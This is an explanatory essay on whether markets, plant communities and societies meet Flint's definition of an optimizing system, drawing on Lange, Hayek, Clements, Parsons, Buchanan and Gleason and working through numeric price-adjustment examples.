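# Markets, ecosystems and societies as optimizing systems without a central optimizer

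## What counts as an optimizing system, and how to test a collective

An optimizing system moves towards a small set of end states from many different starting points, and continues to do so when disturbed. A growing tree behaves this way. Markets, ecosystems and human societies sometimes appear to as well. Prices in many markets settle near the level where supply matches demand, forests grow back after fires, and countries rebuild after wars, usually without anyone directing the whole process. Economists, ecologists and AI-safety researchers have all written about whether such collectives really are optimizing systems, and where the end state comes from if no part of the collective contains a plan for it. This matters in practice to AI researchers because companies now run AI agents in large teams, which might settle into a state that nobody set as a goal for any of the agents.

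Some writers think a market or an ecosystem does have a target in this sense. Others say that an order nobody designed has no target. Still others accept that a market converges but deny that this makes it anything like an agent. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "optimizing" means.

### Flint's definition

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system in terms of its configuration space, the set of all states the system could be in. Some of those states form a basin of attraction. If the system starts anywhere in the basin and is left alone, it ends up in a target set, which may hold one state or many but must be smaller than the basin. The system must also keep tending towards the same target set after a perturbation, which is an outside change to its state while it is running. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems (systems whose state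 changes over time as a function of the state itself) usually call a target set an "attractor", and Flint acknowledges that the two ideas are very close.

Flint treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as a single system and looks only at how the whole system behaves. Because this definition doesn't require a separate optimizer, it might apply to markets and forests.

A tree qualifies as an optimizing system. If a sealed plot of fertile ground, 100 metres on each side, contains one tree, the plot moves towards an arrangement in which the tree is fully grown, whether the tree starts as a seed or half grown. Cutting off a branch changes the final shape but not that tendency, and even a tree felled at the base can sprout a new trunk. No part of the plot does the optimizing. Natural selection produced the species, but it does not drive this one tree's growth. The tree's DNA is a better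 candidate, but every cell carries a copy, and the DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the water and nutrients that the rest of the tree collects.

A billiard table with the balls in motion fails. Move one ball a few inches and the balls come to rest somewhere else. A satellite fails for a different reason: a nudge puts it into a slightly different orbit, and nothing draws it back to the old one. (Later in the essay Flint lists an orbiting satellite as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in which the system goes round a fixed loop of states. The earlier verdict is the better one, because a system on a true limit cycle returns to its loop after a small push.)

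Passing is cheap. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley passes, so a pass by itself implies nothing about intelligence or purpose, and Vanessa Kosoy has objected that the definition leaves out learning, which an agent needs. Flint therefore adds three measures by which optimizing systems differ:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system without stopping it from reaching its target, and how large those disturbances can be. A self-driving car copes if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone alters the part of its computer's memory that holds critical code.
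- Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part that optimizes from the part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality and a tree has none.
- Retargetability is how small a change gives the system a different target while it still converges. A few altered memory cells will send the robot's vase to another spot. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. The tree lies in between, since new leaf shapes would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

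*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) formally defines robustness and retargetability in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. A pattern of cells p is robust for a set of target states P within a collection of possible surroundings C if, for every surrounding in C, the run that begins with p placed in that surrounding reaches P at some step. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. The pattern is retargetable over a set of possible targets if there is some C such that, for each target in the set, a small change to p produces a pattern robust for that target within C.

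The exercise suggested that the two measures may conflict. A pattern that works as a computer is easy to retarget by changing its input, but this also means it is not robust to surroundings that change its input by accident. The essay leaves open how far this trade-off extends. If it extends to collectives, a market that a regulator can redirect with a small rule change can also be redirected by a small accident.

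### Power, time and what the essay leaves open

No system counts as an optimizing system for ever. If the plot with the tree in it were sealed, everything inside would eventually become a uniform gas, by the second law of thermodynamics. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power when judging the system, or fixing a time horizon and asking only whether the system tends towards its target until then.

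A test of any collective has to allow for outside inputs and a limited time horizon, because a forest runs on sunlight, a city runs on food and fuel from elsewhere, and neither is permanent. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of how each allowance can hide problems. A farming region may survive a drought only because the state sends in supplies, and if many regions need the same help, the resilience of the state itself is in doubt. The choice of time horizon matters just as much. Iron axes probably helped early agricultural societies persist by letting people clear more forest and grow more food. Once they had cleared too much, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil, but an observer who stopped watching before then would have judged the society resilient.

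The essay is also vague about how small the target set must be. Flint requires it to be small relative to the basin, which excludes the universe as a whole. The universe drifts towards maximum disorder, but nearly every possible arrangement of matter is already disordered, so the "target" takes up almost the whole basin. There is no agreed way to measure size in less extreme cases. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* considers counting the states in the target set, or measuring the length of its shortest description, and settles on neither. *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page from the research group Dovetail, describes the field as still lacking an accepted formal definition of optimization.

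The larger gap for this report is that Flint doesn't work through any market, ecosystem or society. Flint refers to "the optimizing system of life on Earth" and describes an existential catastrophe as that system moving past the edge of its basin, but never states its variables or target set. Two of the essay's other cases come close, but neither helps with a collective in which nobody has a blueprint. In the first, a building crew in a sealed chamber replaces any wall that an intruder removes during the night, and the crew's target is written down in a blueprint. In the second, a person is trying to earn money, and Flint considers that person "together with the whole human economy", but the target is a high balance in one person's bank account and the economy is only the setting.

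### Four questions for a collective

To apply the definition to a collective, one has to fill in what the essay leaves blank. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What variables describe the collective?
2. What target can one name before watching it?
3. Which disturbances does it recover from?
4. Does the target stay put when something disturbs the state?

Ecologists reached a similar list after long confusion over terms. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 different concepts of stability and judged the word "stability" too ambiguous to be useful on its own. They replaced it with three properties, which are staying essentially unchanged, returning after a temporary disturbance, and persisting through time. Only returning bears directly on Flint's definition. A rock on a beach stays a rock, but it would not become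 one again if it were crushed. An institution that has lasted for centuries may also have no tendency to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. Grimm and Wissel also asked authors making any claim about stability to state the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales of space and time.

**Variables.** Whether a system passes the test can depend entirely on the level of description, meaning the variables chosen to describe it. The billiard table fails when described by where the balls come to rest, but passes when described only by their speeds, because friction brings every ball to a stop however often someone interferes. The tree passes when described as "a full-grown tree" but would fail as "this exact arrangement of branches". If a forest burns and regrows with the same number of species, but different ones, it has returned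 to its earlier state by number of species but not by which species it contains. Neither description is wrong. A coarser description generally makes the test easier to pass, but the target then rules out less, so a claim that a collective converges means little unless the level of description is given.

**Naming the target in advance** is a simple safeguard against claiming afterwards that a system was heading for whatever it ended up doing. *Defining optimization* compares such claims with the argument that, for any series of choices, one can invent a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that the choices maximize. It does not treat the problem as fatal, but says a good definition should deal with it.

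One good way to name it is to find a potential function, a quantity that falls (or rises) at every step of a process and so marks where the process will stop. The idea comes from physics, where a ball in a valley comes to rest at the point of lowest potential energy. Wright notes in *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* that many computer methods work the same way, by stepping downhill. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to lower (x² − 2)². With a first guess of 1, the quantity equals 1. The next guess is 1.004, which lowers the quantity to about 0.984, and it keeps falling until x² equals 2. If someone changes the estimate to 3 halfway through, the program just descends from there.

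The function also shows where the basin ends. From a first guess of −1, the program descends to minus the square root of two, where the quantity is also zero, so Flint's statement that the first guess can be any number is not quite right. Some processes have no potential function. If a system keeps cycling through the same states, no quantity can fall at every step, because it must return to its old value each time the cycle repeats. Whether price adjustment in a market has a potential function is a question for economic theory.

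**Disturbances.** No system recovers from everything. Carpenter and colleagues say that anyone assessing resilience must specify the configuration and the disturbances of interest, that is, "resilience of what to what". A market that recovers from a bad harvest may not recover from the collapse of the courts that enforce its contracts.

Recovery also has two separate aspects, which are how fast a system recovers and how large a shock it can recover from. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in *Alternative stable states in ecology*, picture an ecological community as a ball on a surface with valleys. The steepness of a valley's sides governs how quickly the ball rolls back after a small push, while the valley's width governs how large a push the ball can take before it rolls into a different valley. A collective could therefore recover quickly from small shocks even if a slightly larger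 one would move it into a different state.

**Whether the target stays fixed.** In the same picture, moving the ball disturbs the state, while reshaping the surface changes the conditions that determine where the valleys lie. Flint's definition requires the target to stay fixed only when the state is disturbed. If a government bans a product and its market settles at a new price, the market has not failed the test, because the ban changed the conditions. If a single large purchase permanently raises the price and nothing else has changed, the price was not a fixed target.

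A lake illustrates the difference. Carpenter and colleagues describe lakes that can be either clear or clouded by algae, depending on phosphorus. The amount dissolved in the water changes quickly, while the amount in the sediment changes slowly. Wherever the water starts, it clears if the sediment holds little phosphorus and turns cloudy if the sediment holds a lot, in which case the only remedy is to reduce the phosphorus in the sediment. At levels in between, the lake returns to clear water after a small influx of phosphorus but not after a large one. The influx disturbs the lake's state, while the slow build-up in the sediment shrinks the basin of the clear state until it is gone. Someone who tracked only the water might see the lake recover from several influxes and then fail to recover from one no bigger than the others.

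There is not always a clear line between state and conditions. Beisner and colleagues call the distinction "a matter of formulation". Modellers treat quantities that respond quickly to the rest of the system as variables, and those that respond slowly or not at all as fixed parameters. In their example, if boats take fish at a rate unrelated to the size of the stock, fishing pressure is a condition, and an increase in it reshapes the surface. If the fleet reacts quickly to the stock, fishing pressure is part of the state, and the same increase only moves the ball. This difficulty arises constantly with societies, because their members make the laws they live under. A law is a fixed condition over a month, but it is one of the things the society changes over a century. Anyone who says that a society returned to its old course therefore has to specify the period and whether the laws returned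 too.

Markets raise it too. The economist Duncan Foley points out that people who trade before prices have settled still end up with no profitable exchanges left to make, but the final prices and the distribution of wealth depend on the order in which they happened to trade. The fixed target is therefore the absence of profitable exchanges rather than a particular list of prices.

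## The case that collectives seek a target

The idea that a collective can head for a particular end state is much older than Flint's definition. Economists, ecologists and sociologists each arrived at a version of it that relied on negative feedback rather than on anyone inside the collective steering. In negative feedback, a departure from some level sets off responses that shrink the departure.

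### Markets as machines for solving equations

The Polish economist Oskar Lange came to the question through a debate about socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had claimed that planners without market prices could not tell which way of building a railway cost least. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) recounts that Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already provided a kind of answer by showing that the best allocation of resources under socialism solves the same equations as a perfectly competitive market. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that no planning office could solve thousands of simultaneous equations in practice.

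Lange argued in 1936 and 1937 that nobody has to solve the equations for equilibrium prices on paper. A planning board can start with any prices it likes. It then raises the price of every good with positive excess demand, meaning buyers want more than is on offer, and lowers the price of every good with negative excess demand. If all goes well, prices settle where excess demand is zero for every good, and those prices are the solution. Léon Walras had described this procedure, called tâtonnement (French for "groping"), in the nineteenth century. The board doesn't need to know the final prices in advance, only whether each good is in shortage or surplus.

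In a later essay, published in 1967 after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He also noted that an engineer could build an electronic circuit that imitates tâtonnement by feeding each error back as a correction, so one can equally describe the market as such a circuit made of people. He called the market one of the oldest devices for solving simultaneous equations, and a servo-mechanism, the engineering term for a device that corrects itself by feedback. In Flint's terms, the variables are prices, the target is the solution to the equations, and the basin contains every list of prices from which the corrections lead to that solution.

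In the 1930s Lange took it for granted that tâtonnement converges, but in his later essay he wrote that real markets adjust slowly, oscillate, and may not converge at all. His examples included the business cycle and the cobweb cycle, in which farmers plant according to last year's price, so a high price leads to a glut, the glut to a low price, and the low price to a shortage.

Prices can move further and further from equilibrium even when each correction is in the right direction. Suppose that at a price of p buyers want 100 − 2p units of a good and sellers offer 20 + 2p. Excess demand is then 80 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 20. Let the price start at 30, and let each new price equal the old one plus k times excess demand, where k measures how strongly the price reacts.

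- If k is 0.1, the price goes to 26, then 23.6, and closes in on 20.
- If k is 0.4, it goes to 14, then 23.6, and still closes in on 20, from alternate sides.
- If k is 0.5, it alternates between 10 and 30 for ever.
- If k is 0.6, it goes to 6, then 39.6, and the swings keep growing.

Lange also accepted that the market solves its equations only for given tastes, techniques and resources. Investment changes all of these. For example, people wanted television sets because an industry had begun to make them. Price changes also make some people richer and others poorer. Lange treated this mainly as a political nuisance for socialist managers, but people who have gained or lost money also buy different things, so the target can move while prices are still adjusting.

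Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, describe another route to convergence, in which firms set prices from their costs. Each firm totals its wages and input costs, adds a mark-up and posts the resulting price, which then enters other firms' costs. Errors shrink as they pass from one price to the next because any viable economy produces more of its basic goods than it uses up. If a bushel of grain takes half a bushel of seed to grow, seed priced £4 a bushel too high adds only £2 to the cost of each bushel harvested, and £1 the year after. A mark-up enlarges the error, and in this example a mark-up of 100 per cent would stop it shrinking. Cockshott and Cottrell add that if output depended on inputs in a strongly non-linear way, prices would be chaotic and useless as a guide.

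They consider exactly where prices end up unimportant for their purpose. The end point matters a good deal for Flint's test, because prices that cover costs plus a mark-up need not be the prices at which excess demand is zero, so two people could agree that a market converges but disagree about its target.

### Knowledge that nobody has whole

Hayek was Lange's opponent, but he gave perhaps the best account of how a market could adjust without a centre. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the facts that ought to determine prices never exist in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows about short-lived opportunities. By the time such facts reached a central office as statistics, they would have lost the details that made them useful.

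Hayek uses tin as an example. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price of tin rises, and its users use less of it without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the effect spreads to people who have never heard of the mine. Hayek compares people responding to these prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

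Hayek also uses this process to explain why a country's output of goods changes little from week to week although individual suppliers fail all the time. He argues that output stays steady because other suppliers step in when one fails to deliver. He rejects the law of large numbers as an explanation because there are too few firms for random failures to cancel out. The feedback he describes operates at the level of total output, restoring the flow of goods but not the original list of suppliers.

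Cockshott and Cottrell object that users of tin need to know more than its price. If tin is scarce because the miners are on strike, it makes sense to wait, but if the ore is running out, it makes sense to redesign the product. The objection seems right, but it only partly weakens Hayek's account. Users who don't know the cause of the scarcity still economize, though they may do so too much or too little.

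It is less clear how far Hayek belongs on Lange's side. He wrote that adjustments are probably never perfect, and he marvelled that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction". He considered the equations of equilibrium a useful preliminary that leaves out the social process itself. Cottrell and Cockshott report that later writers in the Austrian tradition treated equilibrium as at best a limit that no real economy reaches, because tastes and technologies keep changing. James Buchanan denied that a market order has a target at all. Hayek's paper therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that markets correct themselves than to the claim that they reach a final state.

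### Vegetation and its climax

Succession is the sequence of communities that occupy a site after a disturbance. In 1916 the American plant ecologist Frederic Clements argued that every succession in a region leads to the same final community, the climax, and that the region's climate determines what it is. He returned to the subject in *Nature and Structure of the Climax* (1936).

The process begins when something lays ground bare. Seeds arrive, some take hold, and the plants compete. The decisive step is what Clements called reaction, the effect of the plants on their own habitat. Pioneers on bare rock help soil to form and hold water, while plants at the edge of a pond help to fill it in. These changes make the habitat better for other species, which replace the earlier plants and change the habitat in turn. The replacement stops only when the dominant plants, usually trees where the climate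 allows, alter the light and soil enough to keep new species out.

Because dry sites become moister and wet ones drier, very different starting points should lead to the same community, which means a wide basin and a small target set. Clements thought the climax would last as long as the climate did, unless a new dominant species arrived from another region. He also thought development resumes as soon as a disturbance ends. A cleared site usually keeps its soil, so it can skip the early stages.

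Clements went further and called the community an organism that is born, matures, reproduces and dies. He compared regrowth after a clearing to a plant sprouting from a shoot, as Flint's felled tree does. The comparison drew much criticism, notably from the botanist Henry Gleason, but the prediction does not depend on it. If ponds, dunes and abandoned fields all became the same forest, vegetation would pass Flint's test whether or not the forest counted as an organism.

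Clements knew that no real landscape is uniform. A rabbit burrow or a wheel track starts its own small succession, so even the most stable community is never in complete equilibrium. His claim is about which plants dominate a region, and it allows that small patches may always be at an earlier stage.

Other ecologists kept the idea of a target but loosened it. Arthur Tansley allowed several climaxes within one climate, each in balance with local conditions such as soil, which replaces one large basin with several smaller ones. In 1969 Eugene Odum described succession as orderly and predictable, leading to an ecosystem that supports the greatest possible mass of living things for the energy flowing through it. This is a coarser target than Clements's, because two forests with no species in common could both meet it.

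### Societies and their roles

The best-known version for societies comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. *The Social System* (Parsons, 1951) starts with two people who each do what the other expects. Each responds with approval, which gives the other a reason to carry on. Parsons calls the tendency of such an arrangement to continue "the first law of social process" and compares it to Newton's law of inertia. A body's motion needs explaining only when its speed or direction changes, and he proposes to treat settled social behaviour the same way.

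Disturbances then come from two main sources. Children are born without knowing the roles adults fill, and adults who know their roles sometimes refuse to follow them. Parsons assigns a mechanism to each.

Socialization deals with the first. A small child depends on its parents' love, and the parents gradually stop rewarding infantile behaviour and approve of more grown-up behaviour instead. If the child feels secure enough to bear the frustration, it adopts its parents' standards as its own. Parents don't need an opinion about the stability of society to do this, but when many families do it, they produce a new generation able to fill the old roles.

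Parsons defines deviance as behaviour that disturbs the equilibrium of an interaction. Social control is whatever motivates people to give up their deviance and conform again, and he calls it a re-equilibrating mechanism. He also describes what happens when control fails. If someone does good work and a colleague disapproves of it, the first person may hide their resentment and become anxious for praise. The anxiety makes them harder to satisfy, so the colleague gives even less approval, and the anxiety grows. Parsons calls this a vicious circle and thinks it lies behind deviant behaviour from neurosis to crime. It rarely continues unchecked, because both people have other needs and relationships, but deviance beyond certain limits can change a social system or break it up.

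This is the weakest of the cases, for two reasons. Parsons openly assumes that settled interaction tends to continue, so his first law is not evidence that it does. He also says equilibrium may return because the colleague gives approval again or because the first person learns to want something else. In the second case, the system has settled in a changed state. If any new arrangement counts as equilibrium restored, nobody can name the target before the disturbance, and the theory is consistent with both a revolution and a return to the old order.

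### Feedback without a plan

These theories all rest on much the same reasoning. Each part of the collective responds to something close at hand, such as a shortage, the shade under a canopy or a neighbour's disapproval. The response reduces whatever provoked it, and the parts keep responding until they reach a state with nothing left to respond to, which is the target. In the market for one good described above, the target is a price of 20. It follows from what buyers and sellers want, and the price can reach it without anyone having worked it out. The target isn't recorded anywhere in this market, whereas Flint's building crew has a blueprint and a thermostat has a temperature set on its dial.

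If no part contains the target, the collective should still tend towards the same state when its parts are replaced, as when traders retire, trees die or one generation succeeds another. The AI-safety researcher Andrew Critch describes similar processes, which continue to their end no matter which agents carry out the steps.

Negative feedback is not quite enough, as the runaway prices showed. The responses must also be weak enough or prompt enough not to overshoot. Most collectives also contain positive feedback, in which a departure leads to further departure. Parsons's vicious circle is one case. Clements's theory depends on another, since each early community makes its habitat less suitable for itself, and only the climax community creates conditions that favour its own survival. A defender of any of these theories must therefore show that restoring responses outweigh the amplifying ones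 near the proposed target. Jon Elster makes a similar demand when he asks social theorists to identify a mechanism rather than point to a useful result. Lange can meet this demand most easily, because he specifies what each price responds to and how.

The theories differ in what they predict after a disturbance:

| Account | Disturbance | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
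| Lange | Something pushes prices away from equilibrium, while tastes, techniques and resources stay the same | Prices return to the values that solve the supply and demand equations, perhaps after some swings | Prices settle at other values, cycle without end or move further away |
| Hayek | A source of supply fails or a new use appears | People who don't know the cause use less of the good and turn to substitutes | Use stays the same until somebody explains the shortage or gives an order |
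| Clements | Fire, felling or ploughing clears a site and then stops | The dominant species of the regional climax return | Sites with the same climate keep different dominant species |
| Parsons | Members break the norms, or newcomers arrive who have not learned them | Upbringing and social control restore the earlier roles and norms | The society settles into lasting new roles and norms |

The entry for Parsons is stricter than his own text, which allows the equilibrium to change. Without the stricter version there would be nothing to test. The entry also applies his account of two people to a whole society, where the people who enforce the norms may be those who have lost a war or a revolution.

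Clements's prediction needs a time limit, because a forest can take centuries to mature and without a limit a defender can always say that a field full of shrubs has not reached its climax yet. Lange's prediction needs a time limit too, since a price that is still swinging may or may not be settling down. But many markets adjust within days or hours, and an experimenter who sets the supply and demand can calculate the equilibrium price before trading starts.

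## The case that a spontaneous order has no target

A spontaneous order is a social pattern that many people produce without intending it, such as the allocation of goods in a free market. Some of the economists who most admire such orders deny that these orders tend toward any particular end state. The American economist James Buchanan made the argument most sharply, in a note of less than two pages.

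### Buchanan's argument

Norman Barry (1982), in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, wrote that undesigned social patterns "appear to be a product of some omniscient designing mind". Nearly everyone who teaches economics has said something similar. In a note published the same year, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, Buchanan replied that defenders of the market who talk this way may be conceding the argument.

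Anyone who compares the market's result to a design must think that one could specify the result separately from the trading. An economist would say that a designer who knew everyone's utility function and every limit on resources could work out who ends up with what and impose that allocation. Buchanan points out that this assumes people arrive with complete preferences, which trading only brings to light. He thinks that in such a world nobody really chooses anything, and the market's only advantage over a planner is that it saves the planner from gathering information. Lange and Hayek had debated in much the same terms.

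Buchanan rejects the assumption, arguing that people form their preferences in the course of choosing. An observer can afterwards write down a function that they behaved "as if" they were maximizing, but that function is a product of their choices. Traders don't know what they will choose until they enter the market, so there is nothing for even an omniscient designer to know beforehand. He concludes that the designer's task is logically impossible unless one denies free will. The order is "defined as the outcome of the process that generates it", so without the trading there is no allocation to aim at.

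The argument's weak step is to infer that nobody could know what traders will choose from the fact that the traders themselves don't know yet. A parent can often predict what a child will order in a restaurant before the child has decided. If preferences form by a regular rule as people trade, a designer who knew the rule could work out the result trade by trade. Only an appeal to free will rules this out, and that is a strong assumption for a claim about prices.

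Flint's definition makes the appeal unnecessary, because a system can be predictable without having a target. Someone with enough data could predict exactly where billiard balls will stop, but the balls have no target arrangement, because moving one of them changes the result. A market would lack a target for the same reason if the state it settled into depended on the path it took.

A small change to the earlier market for one good, whose price settled at 20, shows how this could happen. Sellers still offer 20 + 2p units at a price of p, but buyers now want 20 + 4h − 2p instead of 100 − 2p, where h is the price they have come to think of as normal. If h stays at 20, demand is the same as before. In this version, however, h moves a tenth of the way towards the current price at each step, and the price still changes by 0.1 times excess demand, which is now 4(h − p).

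- From a price of 30, with h at 20, the price goes to 26, 24 and 23 and comes to rest at 22, where h has risen to meet it.
- From a price of 10, with h at 20, it comes to rest at 18.

The market can settle at any price once buyers are used to it. A designer who knew the rule for h could calculate the 22 in advance, so Buchanan's claim that this is impossible fails here. But a shock to the price permanently changes where it settles, so no single price is the target, which is most of what Buchanan wanted to show.

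Buchanan later narrowed the claim in *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism* (Buchanan and Vanberg, 2002), which separates reactive choices from creative ones. An economist can predict, within limits, how farmers and their customers will react to a change in rainfall. A creative choice, such as starting a new kind of business, creates new possibilities. Because people keep making such choices, the market has no maximum to reach. Many people only react, but anyone may act creatively at any time.

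Creative choice is a harder problem for Flint's definition than shifting tastes. The definition starts with the set of all states the system could be in, which for a market requires a list of goods. A list made in 1970 would not have included smartphones.

Denying that a market has a target makes its order harder to explain, and this problem divided Buchanan's allies in the Austrian school. According to Vaughn, Ludwig Lachmann and others held that if undetermined choices create the future, it is incoherent to speak of moving towards a particular equilibrium. Their opponents replied that unless entrepreneurs tend to bring people's plans into line with one another, the school could no longer claim to explain why markets are orderly. The reply seems fair, because someone who says that a market has no target must still explain why a loaf costs about the same in shops across a city.

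### An order that serves no single ranking of ends

In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), Hayek objected to calling a country's market an "economy". In the strict sense, an economy is a household, farm or firm that divides its means among competing ends according to one plan and one ranking of those ends. A market connects many such economies, each with its own ranking. Hayek called this a catallaxy, from a Greek verb that meant both "to exchange" and "to change from enemy into friend".

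People can trade without agreeing about ends, and they often gain more when their needs differ more. A shoe manufacturer serves thousands of strangers and might disapprove of what some of them do. Hayek therefore denies that the market meets society's more important needs first, because society has no common ranking of needs. Prices can't supply that ranking, because they depend on what people can afford as well as on what they want. People's incomes come from the same market, so judging the market by the value of its output at market prices is circular.

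This is a good argument that a market has no purpose of its own, but a system can pass Flint's test without ranking ends, as a ball in a valley does. The circularity is also a weaker objection to a target than to a score, because someone who knows what everybody wants and owns at the start can solve for prices and incomes together.

A few pages later, Hayek describes something very like a target. Each producer looks for the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. If all of them succeed, the market reaches what he calls the horizon of catallactic possibilities, where nobody can produce more of one good without producing less of another. If a country makes only bread and cloth, everything it could produce fills an area on a graph of the two quantities, and the horizon is the curve along the outer edge. The curve is a small set compared with the area, and one can describe it without knowing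 how much bread people will want.

The horizon is also a coarse target, because it doesn't determine how much bread and cloth the country makes. That depends on demand, and therefore partly on who is rich. Hayek claims only that the market steadily approaches the horizon, which moves when resources become scarcer or more plentiful.

*Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market* (Sugden, 2024) shows that both men denied that society has a single objective to maximize, but were far apart on whether the market solves a problem for society. Hayek thought it solved one that every society faces, how to use knowledge scattered among its members. Buchanan recognized no such problem. In a 1964 essay he objected to describing the market as a "computational device", which is close to Lange's description of it, and wrote that it is "not a means toward the accomplishment of anything". His model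 was Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who trade because each gains.

On Hayek's account, a market can therefore do its job badly, for instance by leaving a country well inside its horizon. Buchanan's account rules out this kind of failure because he defines the order as whatever voluntary trade produces. But Sugden reports that Buchanan's 1964 essay still treated competitive equilibrium as a tendency of the market, so the 1982 note went further.

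### Plant communities as coincidences

Ecologists had a similar dispute half a century earlier. Clements had argued that vegetation develops towards a climax fixed by climate. Gleason (1926), in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association*, replied that a plant association, a stretch of fairly uniform vegetation, is "not an organism, scarcely even a vegetational unit, but merely a coincidence".

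In Gleason's account, what grows on a patch of ground depends on which seeds happen to arrive and which of them can live in the conditions there. Plants already on the site help to make those conditions, for example by casting shade, so he accepted that species affect each other. But each species responds to the conditions individually, regardless of which species it usually grows with. Along the Mississippi, one mile of floodplain forest looks just like the next, yet almost every species changes over several hundred miles, with no sensible place to draw a boundary.

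He asks the reader to imagine identical pools dug in farmland, far from any natural wetland. The wind brings cattail seeds to some, and birds bring other water plants to the rest. Within three or four years each pool looks different. As they silt up, one becomes a willow thicket and another a buttonbush thicket. No shrub seeds happen to reach a third, so it becomes a small meadow. Clements would have expected them all to end as the same community.

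Gleason's pools are a thought experiment, and he also explains why similar vegetation so often recurs. Sites in one region receive much the same seeds, and similar conditions select the same species from them. If conditions hold steady for long enough, continued arrivals smooth out the early differences. A site then tends to contain every nearby species that can grow there, and an ecologist could list those species in advance.

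One of Gleason's examples looks like a return to a climax. Loggers fell a beech and maple forest in northern Michigan, and fire burns the clearing. Fireweed, raspberries and elder take over for a few years, until saplings of the original hardwoods grow above them and restore the forest. Gleason adds that the shrubs might last much longer if loggers had also felled every forest near enough to supply seed. So he disagrees with Clements less than the word "coincidence" suggests. He thinks the end state depends on the local supply of seeds as well as on climate, and that conditions often change before the vegetation reaches it.

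### Targets fitted after the fact

Gleason kept the word "climax" but used it for any stage at which effective changes have ceased. An ecologist can always find such a climax by waiting until the vegetation stops changing and naming whatever is there. If the state where a system stops counts as its target, every system that settles has a target. Even the billiard table would have one, since an observer could call each new arrangement the target of the new shot. No result could count against such a claim. Barry warns that laws that evolve without a designer may run into dead ends, which would also be targets by this standard.

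The same objection came up in a 2010 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*. A commenter called "shadow" in the replies applied it to objective functions, the quantities that a process is meant to maximize. In a proper optimization problem, one states the function first and then searches for the best solution. People who call an economy an optimizer often choose the function afterwards, to fit what they have seen. World output has risen, for example, but it doesn't follow that the world economy maximizes output. The objection was relevant to the thread because another participant maintained that the whole world is an optimization process.

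According to one reply, a theory can survive this objection even if the objection is correct. Biologists measure fitness by counting surviving offspring, but their claim that natural selection increases fitness is not a tautology. They use counts from earlier generations to predict the next, and the prediction could be wrong. Similarly, economists who infer people's preferences from past purchases cannot use those preferences to explain the same purchases, but they can predict that later purchases will be consistent with the earlier ones. Buchanan and Vanberg reject only the empty claim that people maximize whatever they happen to choose.

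The same commenter suggested retargetability as a further test, which offers another way to falsify a theory about a market. In the simple market whose price settles at 20, a tax of 8 per unit on sellers should make the price settle at 24. Anyone who says the market solves its supply and demand equations can publish that prediction before the tax begins.

### When the objection holds

The objection fails wherever someone can compute the end state from facts that the process doesn't alter. The target can then be known before trading starts, and the market can miss it. Experimenters create these conditions by telling each trader what a good is worth to them. Some everyday markets probably come close, since a morning's haggling over flour does little to change how much bread a baker's customers eat.

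The objection still applies where trading changes what people want. Collectors may admire a painter more because the paintings have become expensive, and investors often judge a share partly by watching its price. In such markets, preferences recorded before trading may be out of date before the price settles.

An experimenter would need to run a market more than once to tell which kind it is. They would first ask people what they want and calculate the end state from the answers. They would then let several similar groups trade from different opening prices, and afterwards ask everyone again. If every group finishes at the calculated state, people's preferences were fixed for practical purposes. If the groups finish in different places and their preferences have changed along with the outcomes, Buchanan is right about that market. The second round of questions is needed because the groups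 could finish at different prices even if nobody's tastes had changed, as Foley's point about early trades implies.

Buchanan's note leaves out a third possibility. Trading might change everyone's preferences in the same way, so that all the groups end at the same state. That market would have a target even though trading shaped the preferences. Nobody could have identified the target before the first run, but the first group's result would predict the others' results, much as one generation's fitness predicts the next generation's.

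Researchers could run a similar experiment with Gleason's pools by digging twenty of them and sowing each with every wetland species in the region, using a different order for each pool. If the pools come to look alike, chance arrivals only delay a common end state. If they stay different depending on which species arrived first, the early plants have changed the conditions for later ones, and the climate and a list of local species are not enough to identify the target.

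## The case that convergence does not make a market an agent

Someone can accept that prices settle and forests regrow but still deny that a market or a forest is anything like an agent. On this view, passing Flint's test shows only that a system tends to settle into certain states. An agent must also be able to pursue a goal in unfamiliar surroundings and rank its options consistently. Most of the argument about markets has been over consistent ranking.

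### Learning as the missing ingredient

Vanessa Kosoy's review of *The ground of optimization* treats the definition as little more than a restatement of "attractor". Kosoy considers the clause about perturbations redundant, since a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin of attraction can't stop it from reaching the attractor.

Kosoy's main complaint is that the definition of optimization covers too much. If it includes bacteria spreading through a population and runaway warming on a planet, a theory of the risks from optimizing systems has to cover pandemics and climate change as well as AI, although the remedies are very different. She describes agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer towards its goal across a class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

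Markets do better on this test than epidemics do. Hayek's tin market adjusts to events that nobody foresaw. Programmers have also built learning programs as markets. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, an essay on the parallels between the two, mentions several in which simple agents bid for the right to act, including the Hayek Machine.

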